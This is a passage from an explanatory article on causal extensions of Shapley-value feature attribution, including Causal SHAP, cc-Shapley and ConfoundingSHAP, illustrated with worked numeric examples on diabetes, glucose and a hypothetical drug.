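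Heskes and colleagues illustrated the method with a model of bike rentals on two days of about 13°C, one in October and one in December. With interventional values, the explanations for both days were much the same and based mainly on temperature. With causal values, the explanations differed because they also included the effect of the season. The causal explanations seem more natural, but there was no known correct answer to compare them with.

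### Learning the graph from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid drawing the graph by hand. Their method starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the links between pairs that are independent after adjustment for others. It directs the remaining links where their pattern allows, then estimates their strengths by regression. It calculates Shapley values from this graph, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

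In one simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink more coffee, which had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP recovered the causal graph and assigned coffee a value of zero. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, assigned 1.95 to coffee and only 0.36 to stress. Measured against ordinary SHAP values from a model without coffee, the typical error for smoking and stress together was about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 1.4 for Kernel SHAP. (These errors are recalculated from the published values because the paper's own figures for these two methods, labeled as root mean squared errors, are actually sums of squared errors.)

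The results on real data are much less decisive. Ng and colleagues added features to a random forest in the order each method ranked them and measured accuracy as they went. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUC was 0.8594 with Causal SHAP and 0.8589 with the runner-up. For colorectal cancer, it was 0.6271 against 0.6263. The standard deviations across five runs were around 0.02, so these leads mean little. Features that predict well also score well on this test, whether or not they are causes.

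The weighting step gives zero to a feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it heavily, so the values no longer describe the model. Rescaling the weighted values can also reverse their signs. Suppose two features have values of 2 and −1, and their shares of the total effect are 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted values are 0.6 and −0.7, which add up to −0.1. To restore the original total of 1, the method multiplies both by −10, giving −6 and 7.

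### Glucose, breakfast and diabetes

Many diagnostic features are effects of the disease, which creates a different problem. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrate intake $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y$ = 1 or 0) and on random noise $U$:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Suppose the glucose reading is 125. The probability of diabetes is about 96 percent if carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 20, but below 0.01 percent if it was 100, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. An accurate model lowers its prediction as carbohydrates rise, so ordinary Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative at high intakes. Someone could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. This mistake is due to collider bias, which arises here because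 glucose is a common effect of breakfast and diabetes.

The "cc" stands for causal context. The method observes the feature under study but treats the other features as if someone had set them:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

It averages this difference over groups $S$ with the usual Shapley weights. If someone set the glucose level directly, it would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the credit for being more informative once breakfast is known. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrates a negative value at high intakes, because they explain the model's output, and the model uses carbohydrates.

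Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 simulated linear systems with eight features each. When a second feature was mainly a collider, observing that feature distorted the first feature's coefficient, but setting its value left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm learned the graphs from the data, but the simulations matched its assumptions of linear effects and non-normal noise. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this.

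They also predicted the level of one protein from seven others whose causal links were already known. The protein PKC, on its own, had a slight positive association with the target. cc-Shapley preserved that association, while ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. This agreement is only weak support for cc-Shapley, because confounding can also distort a simple association.

The method is slow because it fits two models for each combination of a feature and a group of other features. Its values don't generally add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Diabetes causes the high glucose in this example, so a high value assigned to glucose does not mean that lowering glucose would cure diabetes.

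### What a correct graph leaves unsolved

All these methods need a correct graph and assume that no important confounder is missing from the data. Simulations often provide causal information that real records lack. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes another graph-based method and covers 100 to 1,000 features, but its main benchmark uses the equations that generated the data.

The model also has to reflect how the outcome arises. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes causal Shapley values, which average the model's prediction $f(X)$, from do-Shapley values, which average the outcome $Y$. The two can differ widely. In the kidney simulation, causal Shapley values would credit smoking for its effect through hypertension, but they would still credit insulin because the model uses it as a marker for the missing diabetes diagnosis.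 Do-Shapley values would give insulin zero, but calculating them from real records would require data on diabetes.

Even with an accurate model, the right graph and no missing confounder, a Shapley value is not the effect of changing a feature. For a severe patient who takes the invented drug, the values in percentage points are:

| Quantity | Drug |
|---|---|
| Actual effect on this patient's risk | −10 |
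| Interventional value | −5.8 |
| Causal value | −3.0 |
| Asymmetric value | −2.0 |
| cc-Shapley value | +2.8 |

The causal value is small because 80 percent of severe patients take the drug. A severe patient's expected risk is 32 percent, and learning that the patient takes the drug lowers it only to 30 percent. If the drug is considered first, it lowers the risk from 14 to 10 percent, so the average of the two changes is −3 percentage points. The cc-Shapley value is positive because the method removes collider bias but not the association between taking the drug and being severely ill.

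### Explaining treatment effects and confounding

Shapley values can also help within a causal study, provided the analyst is clear about what they explain. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, distinguish four targets. In the drug example, where severity is the only other variable, its Shapley values for a severe patient are:

| What the values explain | Average | Severe patient | Value for severity |
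|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the drug | 24% | 80% | +56 points |
| Risk without the drug | 16% | 40% | +24 points |
| Effect of the drug on risk | −6 points | −10 points | −4 points |
| Confounding in the raw comparison | | | +16.1 points |

The third row comes from a model of treatment effects, which predicts how much each patient would benefit. A high-ranked feature in such a model helps identify patients who benefit more or less than average, but changing the feature would not necessarily change the benefit.

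The last row comes from ConfoundingSHAP. For each group of variables, the method compares the treatment effect after adjusting for only that group with the effect after adjusting for every variable. The difference is the remaining confounding, which Shapley's rule divides among the variables. Here the raw comparison gives +10.1 points and the adjusted effect is −6, so severity accounts for all 16.1 points. Ordinary Shapley values cannot replace this calculation, because a variable that strongly predicts who gets a drug causes no confounding if it doesn't affect the outcome.

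In simulations with 17 variables, the method consistently ranked the five true confounders highest. Brockschmidt and colleagues also used data from a randomized HIV trial. The values were close to zero under the original random assignment, as they should be, and were largest for the true confounders after the researchers introduced confounding artificially. In a study of heart catheterization in intensive care, a score for the severity of acute illness was among the leading confounders, which is clinically plausible.

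ConfoundingSHAP can help a health system decide which variables to collect or link before a study, but it measures only the confounding that the recorded variables can remove. If the diagnosis code marks only half of the severe patients, adjusting for all the recorded variables gives an estimated effect of +5 points. ConfoundingSHAP would then attribute about 5 points of confounding to the code and leave out the other 11.
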